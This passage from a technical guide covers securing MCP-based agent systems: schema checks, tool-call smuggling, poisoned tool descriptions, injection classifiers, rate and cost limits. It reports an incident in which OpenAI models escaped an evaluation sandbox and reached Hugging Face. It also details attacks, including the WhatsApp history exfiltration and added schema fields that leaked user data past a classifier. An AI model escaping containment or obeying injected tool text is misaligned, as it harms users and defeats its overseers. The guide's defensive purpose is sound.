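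Later designs divide agent systems in other ways. CaMeL keeps the planning model away from untrusted data. Perot and Chen use separate gVisor sandboxes to protect the host and other agents. Anthropic describes sub-agents that read untrusted material and return structured facts to the main agent. It warns that this creates a new opening for injection if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's answer more than an ordinary tool result.

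### OpenAI's changes after the July 2026 incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models left an isolated evaluation environment in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since announced stricter rules for its research systems, some already in force and others still in progress.

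OpenAI is moving code written by models into more isolated sandboxes, along with software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. The sandboxes therefore cover an agent's tools as well as the code it writes. New network controls form independent layers, so the failure of one program or supporting service should not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. The company is also restricting access to the files that contain its models.

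OpenAI is using its own models to test these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. It is also collecting more security logs. For models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools on its research systems.

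OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, so they may perform less well against an unfamiliar problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

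## Checking the content of messages and tool calls

A sandbox limits what the payment code can reach, but it has to let the code reach the bank, so the payments server must check the content of each request before the code runs. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server accepts requests from any client that can send them, so the payments server cannot leave this check to the orchestrator's software. The client must also check tool descriptions and results, because they enter the model's context.

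### The order of checks

Each check relies on the one before it, so the server should run them in order and stop at the first failure:

1. **Encoding:** the message is complete, valid text within the server's limits on size and depth.
2. **Parsing:** the text is valid JSON with only one possible reading. A message that contains the same field twice fails here.
3. **Schema:** every required field is present and has the right type, and there are no unknown fields.
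4. **Value ranges:** the amount is positive and below the limit, and the account number has a plausible length.
5. **Meaning in context:** the company has approved the invoice and not yet paid it, and the account matches the supplier register.

Only the check on meaning needs the company's records. It is usually the slowest, which is another reason to leave it until last.

### A schema for the payment call

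MCP describes a tool's arguments in JSON Schema, which can express rules about fields as well as simple ranges. The payments server could publish this schema for `pay_invoice`:

```json
{
  "$schema": "https://json-schema.org/draft/2020-12/schema",
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^S-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "invoice": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{3}$" },
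    "account": { "type": "string", "minLength": 8, "maxLength": 34 },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 10000 },
    "currency": { "const": "EUR" }
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "invoice", "account", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The patterns set the format of supplier and invoice numbers. The 34-character limit is the maximum length of an international bank account number. The last line rejects undeclared fields, which JSON Schema otherwise accepts. Few developers seem to include this line. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) surveyed 5,778 tools on 106 public MCP servers and found that every schema accepted undeclared fields at its top level.

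The genuine payment of 1,840 euros to account `EXAMPLE-0417` passes. A broken agent might send these arguments instead:

```json
{
  "supplier": "S-1042",
  "invoice": "2026-311",
  "amount": "1840 euros",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "priority": "high"
}
```

This is valid JSON, but the amount is text, the account is missing and the schema has no `priority` field. A forged invoice might lead the orchestrator to send a tidier call, identical to the genuine one except that the account is `EXAMPLE-9999`. The checks give these results:

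| Check | Genuine payment | Broken agent's call | Payment to the wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and parsing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Schema and value ranges | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Meaning in context | Pass | Not reached | Fail |

The server should tell the broken agent exactly what is wrong, in a tool execution error that the model can act on:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
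  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "amount must be a number; account is missing; priority is not a known field"
      }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The Agentic AI Foundation describes the same sequence: validate the arguments after the model has written them, return a named failure, then repair the call. The server should not repair the call itself by guessing that "1840 euros" means the number 1840, because another component might guess differently. Some model providers can also force a model's output to fit a schema. In tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, OpenAI's strict mode always produced complete calls, but it doesn't affect changes a gateway makes later.

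The payment to the wrong account passes the schema because `EXAMPLE-9999` is a string of acceptable length. Having the server's code look up the account in the register is simpler than listing every supplier's account number in the schema, which would publish those numbers to the server's clients and require a new schema whenever a supplier changed banks. The code also has to check whether the company has already paid the invoice, which no schema can express. The rules described earlier on where an argument may come from separately protect against the forged account number.

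### Unchecked input that reaches execution

Missing checks can do more damage when a tool starts programs, as with the MCP Inspector flaw mentioned in the first section (CVE-2025-49596, since fixed). The NSA reports that the Inspector accepted unverified input, so attackers could run code by sending it crafted messages. Its proxy, which starts local servers, did not authenticate the requests it received. A schema alone would not have been enough, because a request to start a harmful program can have the right format.

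A malicious website can sometimes get a visitor's browser to send requests to a server on the visitor's own computer. To block these requests, the current Model Context Protocol specification, in *Streamable HTTP* (2026), requires servers to check the `Origin` header, in which the browser names the website that made the request, and to refuse any request whose `Origin` is invalid.

The NSA also describes open-source agents that put tool arguments into commands without checking them, which let attackers run their own commands. A PDF converter that inserts a file name into a shell command has this weakness, because the shell may interpret part of the name as a command. The converter should start the program directly and pass the file name as a separate value. It should also confirm that the file is in the invoice folder.

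### Fuller schemas since July 2026

Earlier versions of MCP supported only basic rules about objects, so developers often put conditional rules in a tool's description or in server code. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July 2026 revision allows the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including alternatives, conditions and references to shared definitions. The payments server could now require, in its schema, an approval number for any payment above 5,000 euros.

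A schema can also refer to a definition at another web address. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids software from fetching such definitions automatically, because a malicious schema could make it request addresses inside the company's network. If a schema can't be validated without an outside definition, the software should reject the schema instead of ignoring the missing definition. Complicated schemas can take a long time to check, so implementations should limit schema depth and validation time.

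Not all model providers support the fuller rules. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent a schema containing alternatives, Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's strict mode each rejected all 80 requests, while OpenAI's default mode accepted them. A tool server that uses the new features may therefore not work with every model.

### When the headers and the body disagree

Since July 2026, MCP requests have carried the method and tool name in their HTTP headers as well as in the body, and the two copies could differ. If the header named a supplier lookup and the body named `pay_invoice`, a gateway that read only the header would apply the rules for lookups, and a server that read only the body would then make a payment.

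Model Context Protocol requires any server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch. The server must return HTTP status 400 and the error code −32020, for example:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "error": {
    "code": -32020,
    "message": "Header mismatch: Mcp-Name does not match the tool in the body"
  }
}
```

It must do the same if a required header is missing or contains invalid characters. The protocol version also appears in both places and has to match.

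A server can also mark arguments in the schema for clients to copy into headers. It could mark the invoice number but not the amount, because MCP allows this only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. Developers should not mark passwords or personal data, because every intermediary on the route could read them.

A gateway that trusts the headers depends on the server to make the comparison. Older versions of the protocol do not require the server to do this, so a gateway that enforces rules on headers should refuse requests that name an older version or no version. The announcement of the final release says that gateways can authorise directly on the headers, but the proposal behind the rule is more cautious about arguments copied into them. These arguments may come from a misled model or a malicious client, so a header that names a customer's account does not show that the caller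 is allowed to use that account.

### One message, two readings

A gateway that reads the body can still approve a different payment from the one the server makes. The JSON standard recommends unique field names within an object but does not forbid repeats. Some parsers keep the first copy of a repeated field, others keep the last, and others reject the message. If the gateway and the payments server keep different copies, the gateway may approve a payment to the registered account while the server pays the attacker. Both programs follow their documentation, and the gateway's log contains only the approved payment.

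Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call this tool-call smuggling, after a similar attack on web servers and their proxies. Their November 2026 study describes six classes of disagreement:

| Class | What components may decide differently |
|---|---|
| Repeated or disguised fields | Which copy counts, and whether two similar names mean the same field |
| Type conversion | Whether to turn text into a number, and how to handle very large numbers |
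| Escapes and Unicode | Whether to decode a character before looking for a blocked word |
| Incomplete streams | How to read a call that stopped partway through |
| Schema interpretation | Whether to fill in default values and keep undeclared fields |
| Call identifiers | Which of several calls an approval or a result belongs to |

Researchers gave identical messages to twelve configurations of argument parsers and five of schema validators, including standard Python and Go software and two official MCP software kits. In 43 of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers, the two parsers gave different results for at least one message with a repeated or disguised field. The two MCP kits gave the same results for those messages, but for 21 of the 22 messages that tested type conversion, one kit accepted the message and the other rejected it. Ordinary control messages produced no differences, so these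 figures show how software handles awkward input, not how often normal calls go wrong.

Some differences arise without an attacker. Of 4,693 distinct schemas from public servers, 558 (11.9 per cent) led to different arguments or different verdicts, nearly always because some components fill in default values and others do not.

The researchers turned three disagreements into attacks on test systems. They cancelled another customer's flight reservation, ran an unapproved shell command and created a file whose name should have been blocked by the guard, the component that approves or refuses calls. They assumed that the attacker controls something on the call's route, such as a gateway, and can rewrite the call after the last component that would tidy it up.

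An attacker who can only write text for the model to read has a harder task. In the raw output the researchers could see, none of the ten models tested put a repeated or disguised field into the call itself. Models did copy such fields into arguments that contained JSON text, which the tool parses separately. With one type of disguised field, a Python guard and a Go tool parsed 82 of 84 copied texts differently. Only 24 of the surveyed tools had an argument described as containing JSON text.

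A malicious server can also exploit a guard that accepts unknown fields. In one test, the server copied the schema of an official file-reading tool and added a required field, with instructions for filling it in. The models filled the field with the name of the user's workstation in 29 of 30 trials. The guard's approved schema was the official one, which allowed undeclared fields, so the guard let the calls through and omitted the extra field from its log. When the researchers changed the approved schema to forbid unknown fields, as the payment schema above does, the guard refused all 207 recorded calls that contained an added field, including calls to ten other tools.

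### Parsing each call once

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested several repairs on nine attack cases, using attackers who knew which repair was in place:

| Repair | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Strict schema validation | 9 |
| Two parsers at the guard, which rejects any disagreement | 1 or 3, depending on the parsers |
| One parse at the guard, which forwards the original message | 9 |
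| Shared parse | 0 |

Schema validation failed because the attack messages fitted the schema. Parsing once at the guard failed because the tool parsed the original message again. The shared parse removes that second reading:

1. One component parses the message, including any argument that the approved schema marks as JSON text.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in their default values.
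3. The guard checks the resulting object.
4. The tool receives that same object instead of the original message.

If the tool runs on another machine, the guard sends the object in a standard form that can be parsed in only one way, along with a message authentication code that covers the object and the call's identifier. An orchestrator's signature would show that nobody had rewritten the message, but two parsers could still read it differently.

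The shared parse stopped all 7,412 crafted messages in a larger test and blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls. The prototype does not check types or handle the alternatives that MCP schemas now allow, so a server still needs a normal schema check. No schema in the survey marked which arguments contained JSON text, so operators would have to add those marks themselves.

Fixing one component at a time is less reliable. MCP's official Go SDK once treated capital and lowercase letters in field names as the same, so its developers replaced the parser. The new parser misread a different kind of disguised name until the parser's developers fixed it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz want MCP to require that every set of arguments have a single valid reading. In the meantime, a company can log what the guard approved alongside what the tool received, which would expose these attacks afterwards.

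### Calls that change meaning while they wait

An unambiguous tool call can still change its effect if the company replaces the tool server before running the call. Kim and Kang (2026) call this schema-epoch drift in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*. An ordinary MCP call specifies the tool and its arguments, but not which version of the tool's description the model read.

Version 1.4.0 of GitHub's tool server makes a new repository private if the call does not specify its visibility, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. A model given the newer description can therefore correctly leave the field out. If an administrator reverts to the older version while the call awaits approval, the same call creates a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced this with unmodified releases. They also tested a hosted OpenAI model with an artificial tool whose default changed while calls awaited approval,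 and all 12 calls followed the new default.

Their defence, formation-consistent dispatch, records the description the model read and the exact version of the tool behind it. The gateway sends the call to that version while it remains in service. It can use a replacement only if all of these conditions hold:

- The record already named the replacement when the model wrote the call.
- An analysis of the replacement's code shows that this particular call stays within the approved effects.
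- The old version has finished its remaining work and left service.

Otherwise the model has to form a new call, which goes through any required approval again.

One comparison used six waiting calls. Three explicitly requested a private repository, and three relied on the default. Accepting the replacement version for every call completed all six but would have made three repositories public. Requiring the original version completed none. Formation-consistent dispatch completed the three explicit calls and stopped the other three.

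The checks added about 0.03 milliseconds on one machine and a median of 10.42 milliseconds in a system spread over several machines. Preparing them is the larger burden, because an expert has to describe the relevant code of each tool. Kim and Kang did this for four tools. Their descriptions covered 29 of 32 releases without changes, and the other three needed manual review.

A simpler precaution is to make important fields required. The payment schema requires a currency, so a new default cannot turn 1,840 euros into 1,840 dollars. This does not help if the server changes how it interprets explicit arguments.

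### The WhatsApp demonstration

A tool's description can influence an agent even if the agent never calls that tool. In the WhatsApp demonstration from the first section, the malicious server offered a harmless-looking tool for daily facts. According to Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the server replaced the tool's approved description the second time it started. The new description contained instructions for the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker and include the user's message history.

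The data left through the trusted WhatsApp server, so a sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped it. The application asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, with the stolen history out of view to the right. A confirmation window should show the whole message, and the recipient's name if it is in the user's contacts.

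Invariant Labs also attacked an agent without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained instructions. The agent read the message in a list of chats and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder than one using a tool description, possibly because developers train models to give tool results less authority.

### Fingerprints of approved descriptions

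The programmer Simon Willison argues that clients should show users each tool's description and alert them if it changes. A client can detect changes by storing a fingerprint when the user approves the tool:

*h* = SHA-256(*C*(*d*)),

where *d* is the tool's full definition and *C* converts it to a standard form. The client computes *h* again whenever it receives the definition, and blocks the tool until the user has approved any change. ETDI, a 2025 proposal that Kim and Kang discuss, likewise stores the approved version and its hash and requires new approval for a changed definition.

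The fingerprint should cover the schemas as well as the description, because a new field can also collect data. The client should store the fingerprint with the server's address, because tool names are unique only within one server and the name a server gives itself does not prove its identity. The NSA reports that attackers have used matching tool names to make software load their code instead of the intended tool.

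A fingerprint shows that the text has changed, but not whether the new text is harmful. If servers update often, users may approve changes without reading them. A description that was malicious when the user first approved it still matches its fingerprint, so someone still has to review each description before the first approval.

A tool's code can also change while its description stays the same. Kim and Kang found this in DBHub, a tool server for databases. One release let a call change data even in read-only mode, and a later release rejected the same call, but the relevant description was the same in both. Detecting such a change requires checking the software itself, for example by hashing the installed program. For a remote server, the client usually has to trust the operator.

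MCP also lets a server attach annotations to its tools, such as a claim that a tool only reads data. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a client should never skip approval because of an annotation from an unknown server.

### Checking what tools send back

A tool server can publish a schema for a tool's results as well as its arguments. The Model Context Protocol requires the server's structured results to fit this schema and recommends that clients check this. For `pay_invoice`, the schema could allow only a payment number and a status of "paid" or "refused", which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction.

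A tool that returns structured data should also return a copy as ordinary text for compatibility with older clients. The text might not match the structured data, so a client that checks the structured data should give the model only that data.

Many tools have to return free text, such as an email or the contents of an invoice. A schema can confirm that the output is text but cannot detect an instruction in it. The client can label the text as untrusted, but the model may still follow an instruction it contains. The NSA warns that an injected instruction can pass down a chain of agents, so the orchestrator should check the sub-agent's reply as carefully as the original invoice.

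### Filters for injected instructions

Some companies use a classifier, a separate model that looks for suspicious text and stops the request. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz encountered one at Anthropic while testing how malicious servers could use an added field. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.5:

| Test with an added field | Requests the classifier stopped |
|---|---|
| Document gives an explicit instruction | 10 of 10 |
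| Ten airline and shop tools with an added field | 17 of 50 |
| Policy document names the attacker's value | 0 of 10 |
| Schema supplies the attacker's value as a default | 0 of 10 |

The classifier stopped explicit commands but missed the same value when it looked like part of the normal task. In the test with ten tools, all 33 requests it did not stop leaked the user's email address. The study was not designed to measure the classifier and did not systematically test how often it blocks harmless requests, so it does not give a general success rate for such filters.

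Models also differ greatly in how well they resist injected instructions on their own. In another test, a document contained an instruction to change an action to "delete". Llama-3.3-70B followed it in all 25 trials, Qwen3.5-9B in 20, Llama-4-Scout in seven and Qwen3.8-27B in none. However, Qwen3.8-27B copied part of the attacker's text into its next tool call in 19 of 25 trials, so a model that doesn't follow an injected instruction can still pass harmful data to a tool.

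Checking where a tool call's arguments came from does not require recognising an instruction. In a study cited by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, a defence that tracked the source of each value reduced the success rate of attacks using manipulated arguments from 93 to 9 per cent.

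## Limits on message size, call rate and cost

A message that passes every check on its sender, permissions and content can still do harm if it is too large, arrives too often or triggers too much paid language model use. The checks also use memory and processor time, so some limits have to apply before they run.

### How one large message exhausts a server

Suppose a program sends the payments server a request of several gigabytes. A carelessly written server can run out of memory or disk space at several points before its schema check rejects the request:

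- It collects the whole body in memory, so memory use grows with every byte that arrives.
- It decompresses the body. Gzip, a common compression format for web traffic, can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so 1 megabyte on the network can become 1 gigabyte in memory.
- It parses the text into objects, which often take several times as much space as the text did. Many parsers use a little more memory for each level of nesting, and a short message with thousands of levels can crash them.
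- It writes the body to a log, which makes another copy and can fill the disk.

### Caps on size and time

The server should apply its defences in the order in which it handles the message:

1. It counts bytes while reading and stops at a fixed cap, before it parses anything. A header may announce the size in advance, but a sender can leave the header out or give a false number, so the server has to count anyway.
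2. It counts again as data comes out of the decompressor, with a separate cap.
3. It limits the depth of nesting. The payment request in the first section has four levels, so a limit of 20 leaves plenty of room.
4. It sets timeouts for receiving the message and for running the tool. Without the first, a sender can hold a connection open by sending one byte at a time. When the second expires, the server should also cancel the work, which would otherwise go on using the processor.
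5. It logs the size and a hash of a rejected message instead of the message itself.

Some tools need large inputs. A 9-megabyte scanned invoice grows to 12 megabytes when a client encodes it as text for JSON. The client can instead store the file and send only a reference to it, which also keeps the file's text out of the model's context until the agent needs it. MCP tool results can contain links in place of content, and a part of an A2A message can give a file's web address. The receiver still has to limit the size of the download and refuse addresses inside its own network.

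### What MCP and A2A leave to implementers

Neither MCP nor A2A sets a maximum message size, so each implementer must choose one, and some MCP libraries had none. OSV's *CVE-2026-67432* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this problem in the official MCP software kit for Ruby. Before version 0.23.0, the kit read and parsed requests of any size, so anyone who could reach a server could exhaust its memory without a credential. According to the security company SecureLayer7's page *CVE-2026-67432*, the new version applies a default cap of 4 mebibytes (about 4.2 megabytes) before it reads or parses the body.

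A message size limit protects a server only if the code enforces it. The server library mcp-framework had an option for the maximum message size, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39313* (2026) reports that the function that read requests never enforced it. A single large request could crash the server until version 0.2.22 fixed the flaw. Operators can catch this kind of mistake by sending an oversized message to a test server.

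Small messages can also fill a server's memory if the server never discards the data it stores about them. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists a flaw in the MCP software kit for Python, which by default kept session data indefinitely and allowed any number of sessions. Since July, servers have issued identifiers in place of sessions, and the Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to define when these identifiers expire and how the server cleans up after them.

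The Model Context Protocol has also moved long-running work into an extension called Tasks, in which a client starts a job and asks for its status later. The network company Akamai warns that attackers could abuse these background tasks to disrupt a service. A cap on unfinished tasks per user would limit this.

Clients need size limits too, because a malicious server can send them endless data. Packagist's *PKSA-p9gd-j6gr-6f9t Security Advisory* describes an MCP software kit for PHP in which the client's buffer kept growing if the server never marked the end of an event. Version 0.7.1 fixed the flaw.

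The first version of the Model Context Protocol specification, from November 2024, required servers to limit the rate of tool calls and recommended that clients set timeouts. It let implementers choose the rate limits and timeout lengths.

### The token bucket

A token bucket is a common way to limit how often a sender may call. Its name has nothing to do with access tokens or model tokens, so "permit" is a clearer word for what the bucket holds. Each sender has a bucket with room for *b* permits, which refills at *r* permits per second. Every request uses one permit:

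```text
when a request arrives at time now:
  permits = min(b, permits + r × (now − last))
  last = now
  if permits ≥ 1:
    permits = permits − 1
    accept the request
  else:
    refuse it with HTTP status 429
```

The bucket holds at most *b* permits at the start of any period and gains at most *rt* over the next *t* seconds, so at most *b* + *rt* calls can pass in that time. With *b* = 20, *r* = 2 and *t* = 60, the maximum is 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 calls. If each message is limited to 1 megabyte, the sender can deliver at most 140 megabytes in that minute.

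With a timeout, the same formula also limits how many calls can be in progress at once. If the server cancels every call after 30 seconds, all unfinished calls started within the last 30 seconds, so there are at most 20 + 2 × 30 = 80. Without a timeout, slow calls could pile up indefinitely even if the sender stayed within the rate limit.

Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting* describes a simpler method, which counts calls in fixed one-minute windows and resets the count to zero at the start of each. Under a limit of 120 calls per minute, a sender could make 120 calls just before a reset and 120 just after, or 240 within a few seconds. The token bucket above allows the same average rate but at most 30 calls in any five seconds.

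Splunk's server has no limits by default. It also counts calls separately on each machine, so an agent whose calls reach four machines could make up to four times as many as the administrator intended.

### Whose calls to count

The server can keep a separate bucket of permits for each agent, each tool and each user, and accept a call only if all the relevant buckets have a permit. A single limit for the whole server would let one runaway orchestrator use up the allowance of every other agent. Limits per tool can allow many supplier lookups but few payments. Limits per user restrict the combined calls of an employee who runs a dozen agents at once.

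These limits depend on authentication. If the payments server identified callers by the name in the message, an attacker could invent a new name for every call and always have a full bucket. The attacker could also use the orchestrator's name to empty its bucket and block its payments. The server should therefore take the client's and the employee's identity from a validated access token. Where open registration lets anyone obtain new client identifiers, the per-client limit is easy to evade, so the per-employee limit matters more.

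Before authentication, the server can count calls only by network address, which is an unreliable way to identify callers because an attacker may control thousands of addresses and a whole company may share one. A loose limit per address can still protect the authentication check from a flood of calls, and stricter limits can apply after it. If all traffic arrives through a gateway, the gateway has to do this counting, because the payments server receives every call from the same address.

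### Costs that size and rate limits miss

Each time an agent calls its model, it normally sends the whole context again, including earlier tool results. Suppose a supplier search returns 50,000 model tokens, roughly 200 kilobytes of English text and well below a cap of 1 megabyte. If the orchestrator makes 20 more model calls, that one result adds 50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 input model tokens. The tool server has handled only one call, so neither its size limit nor its rate limit prevents this.

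Smaller results can add up to the same total. If an agent makes *N* model calls and receives a result of *T* model tokens after each one except the last, the results add

*T* × *N*(*N* − 1) / 2

input model tokens. With *T* = 5,000 and *N* = 21, the total is 1,050,000. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use this formula to show how an attacker who controls a tool's results can run up the agent owner's bill. Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed, so the cost may rise more slowly than the number of model tokens.

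The host application decides what goes back into the context, so it is the natural place for a limit. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit, the maintainers closed the report because they considered this the host's job. Few tool servers limit such costs either. Zhang and colleagues fully reviewed 95 randomly chosen public repositories of MCP servers and connection software, and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost.

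### Measured attacks on cost

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 test sessions with six families of models. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times that of the first model call. Part of this growth is normal, because the model also rereads the history in ordinary sessions. Among sessions with a listed price, 69 attacked sessions cost an average of $0.82 and at most $3.40, while nine ordinary sessions cost an average of $0.014 and at most $0.025.

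A malicious server can also make the model write more. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested servers that led agents through long series of wordy tool calls before returning the correct result. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 model tokens per request instead of 87, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase among the six models was about 66-fold. Agents still completed 76 to 96 per cent of the tasks, so a check of the final answer would usually find nothing wrong. The attack also slowed other work on the same hardware to about half its normal speed.

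The factor of 658 applies to output model tokens for one model on one set of tasks. The researchers used a simulated agent with prepared tool results, and each task needed only one tool. The normal answers were very short, which makes the ratio larger. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study, Clawdrain, which tested the agent software OpenClaw with a real model service. In that more realistic setting, an attack multiplied model-token use by only 6 to 7.

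Newer models can also waste calls. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studied customers who pay a software company a fixed subscription and try to waste its agent's resources. The attack combined tools that truthfully reported that a background operation was unfinished with requests to confirm its completion. In one workplace task, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 made 26 calls instead of five, and Qwen3.8-27B made 200, stopping only at the test's limit of 200 steps. In a separate test with a limit of 40 model turns, Qwen3.8-27B made 40.

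Yu and colleagues selected tasks and attacks that worked well and simulated the background operation, so their results do not show how often this would happen in practice. The same behaviour could arise without an attacker whenever an agent waits for a busy system to finish. A possible remedy, based on one of their control tests, is for the tool to check only the changes that were pending at the first query. In that test, the agent stopped by itself after a median of 22 calls. Ordinary software could also do the waiting and call the model only when the status changes.

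A safety filter that uses a language model can also be attacked. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that text in a document could make such filters reason at far greater length. Across eight models, the filters used 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In a test with several agents sharing one filter, the delay rose by up to 148 times, and one document slowed agents that had never read it.

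When the filter reaches a hard limit on its reasoning, the system must either let the action through unchecked or refuse it, which may block a legitimate user. For payments, refusal or human review is safer. Fixed rules, such as comparing an account with the supplier register, avoid this problem because the computation they need hardly depends on what the document contains.

### Limits in the host application

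A limit on each session caps the loss but may not prevent the attack. In the tests for *Beyond Max Tokens*, caps on model tokens and tool calls worked as intended, but most attacks still succeeded by using up what the caps allowed. Filters for suspicious text and models that reviewed the whole session flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks.

Zhang and colleagues combine four limits, which the host checks before it sends a tool result back to the model. Their middle setting is:

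| What the host limits | Middle setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the model's input | 20,000 model tokens per turn, 50,000 per session |
| Growth from one turn to the next | 10,000 model tokens, or three times the first input if the growth exceeds 2,000 |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in all |
| Cost | $0.10 per session |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at each of three settings. The growth limit usually acted first and raised a false alarm in only two of 1,050 ordinary runs. Recorded attacks cannot adapt, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences, most of which kept growth low. The other limits stopped those, at a cost of up to $0.105. The total can slightly exceed $0.10 because the host adds up the cost after each model call, so it can block only the next one.

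The host can also keep less of the earlier results. In tests on 12 tasks that required information from those results, deleting them gave only two successes with each of two providers. Replacing them with short summaries of facts, which ordinary software produced without another model call, gave 10 successes with one provider and 11 with the other. On tasks with a lot of unnecessary text, keeping the full results cost 21 to 30 per cent more than using summaries.

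### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, reserve the cost of each model call before it starts, so the total cannot exceed the limit. Their system first divides a task into a fixed plan of subtasks, which the agent cannot change. For the invoice, these might be reading it, looking up the supplier and making the payment. When a subtask becomes due, the host gives it a single budget of

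*B* = 1.02 × max(*Y*, *q*₁)

model tokens, rounded up. *Y* is an estimate from ordinary runs, set high enough to cover nearly all of them, and *q*₁ is the reservation for the first model call. If *Y* is 60,000 and *q*₁ is 28,000, the subtask receives 61,200. Restarting it or giving it to another agent does not produce a new budget.

All calls pass through a gateway. Suppose the next model call has 12,000 model tokens of input and may produce at most 16,000 of output:

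1. The gateway reserves 28,000 model tokens. If the subtask has fewer left, the call does not start.
2. The model produces 900, so the call has used 12,900.
3. The gateway returns the unused 15,100 to the subtask's budget.
4. The gateway checks the result and its side effects before it releases the result to the agent.

This design counters each of the three attacks that Chen and colleagues consider in a different way. The host limits context growth by ending each subtask with a short, structured summary and not carrying the conversation forward. Tool outputs have a size limit, and whatever enters the context counts against the budget. The gateway counters forced retries by suspending a subtask when it detects repeated errors or identical calls that make no progress.

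A suspended subtask can continue only with model tokens from a recovery pool, which holds 10 per cent of the task's total. All subtasks share the pool, which never refills and allows at most three attempts. Before repeating a payment, the host would check the company's records to see whether the first attempt had gone through.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but none of these budgets. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest strength of each attack:

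| Test | Average model tokens without budgets | With Bounded Autonomy | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Growing context: up to four additions of 128 kilobytes | 274,700 | 212,800 | From 57% to 43% |
| Large tool output: 512 kilobytes | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Forced retries: four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | From 43% to 48% |

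The system is most useful against large outputs, where it saves 77 per cent of the model tokens with only a small drop in completed tasks. All the added texts would have fitted within a message cap of 1 megabyte. The system is less effective against growing context, where it saves 22.5 per cent of the model tokens and task success falls by 14 points. Repeated interruptions can use up the recovery attempts, which may explain part of the fall.

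Forced retries hardly tested the budgets, because four false timeouts raised use only about a fifth above normal. The small gain in task success is also uncertain. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected agent completed fewer tasks than the unprotected one under the strongest retry and growing-context attacks.

Averaged over all strengths, the recovery pool raised task success from 21 to 58 per cent under growing context, from 23 to 64 per cent under large outputs and from 31 to 55 per cent under forced retries.

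The guarantee on total use holds only if the model provider enforces the maximum output length and no attacker controls the host or gateway. The host also needs a prepared plan for each kind of task and a reliable way to check whether each subtask is finished. A payments process could meet these conditions, but an open-ended research task probably could not. The attacks used fixed text and error messages, so the tests do not show how the system would perform against an attacker who adapted to the budgets.

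### Endless loops

An agent can also waste resources if its developer forgot to limit a loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches agents' source code for loops that can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. The program reported 74 such loops in 6,549 repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. The true number is probably higher, because the program finds only loops visible in the code and cannot detect an agent that keeps trying new but useless ideas.

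Common agent frameworks let developers set a maximum number of steps. According to Hou and colleagues, developers leave the limit out, set it too high to have any effect, or apply it to a part of the program that does not contain the loop. In one project, the code kept calling the model and adding each exchange to the context, and it could stop only if the model returned a response without a web search request.

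Limits on individual agents can also fail when agents delegate to each other. If each agent may make ten model calls, and each call can start a sub-agent with the same limit, three levels of agents can make 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 calls without any agent exceeding its limit. A budget for the whole task prevents this. Every request carries the task's identifier, and the gateway subtracts each call from that budget. A maximum delegation depth stops two agents from handing the same task back and forth indefinitely, even if each exchange costs little.

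The shared budget should separately count resources such as model tokens, money, tool calls and elapsed time. A slow loop may cost little but occupy a server for hours, while a single call to an expensive model can use much of the money. In their tests, Chen and colleagues limited each task to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls, 35 minutes and a fixed number of model tokens.

### Retry storms and circuit breakers

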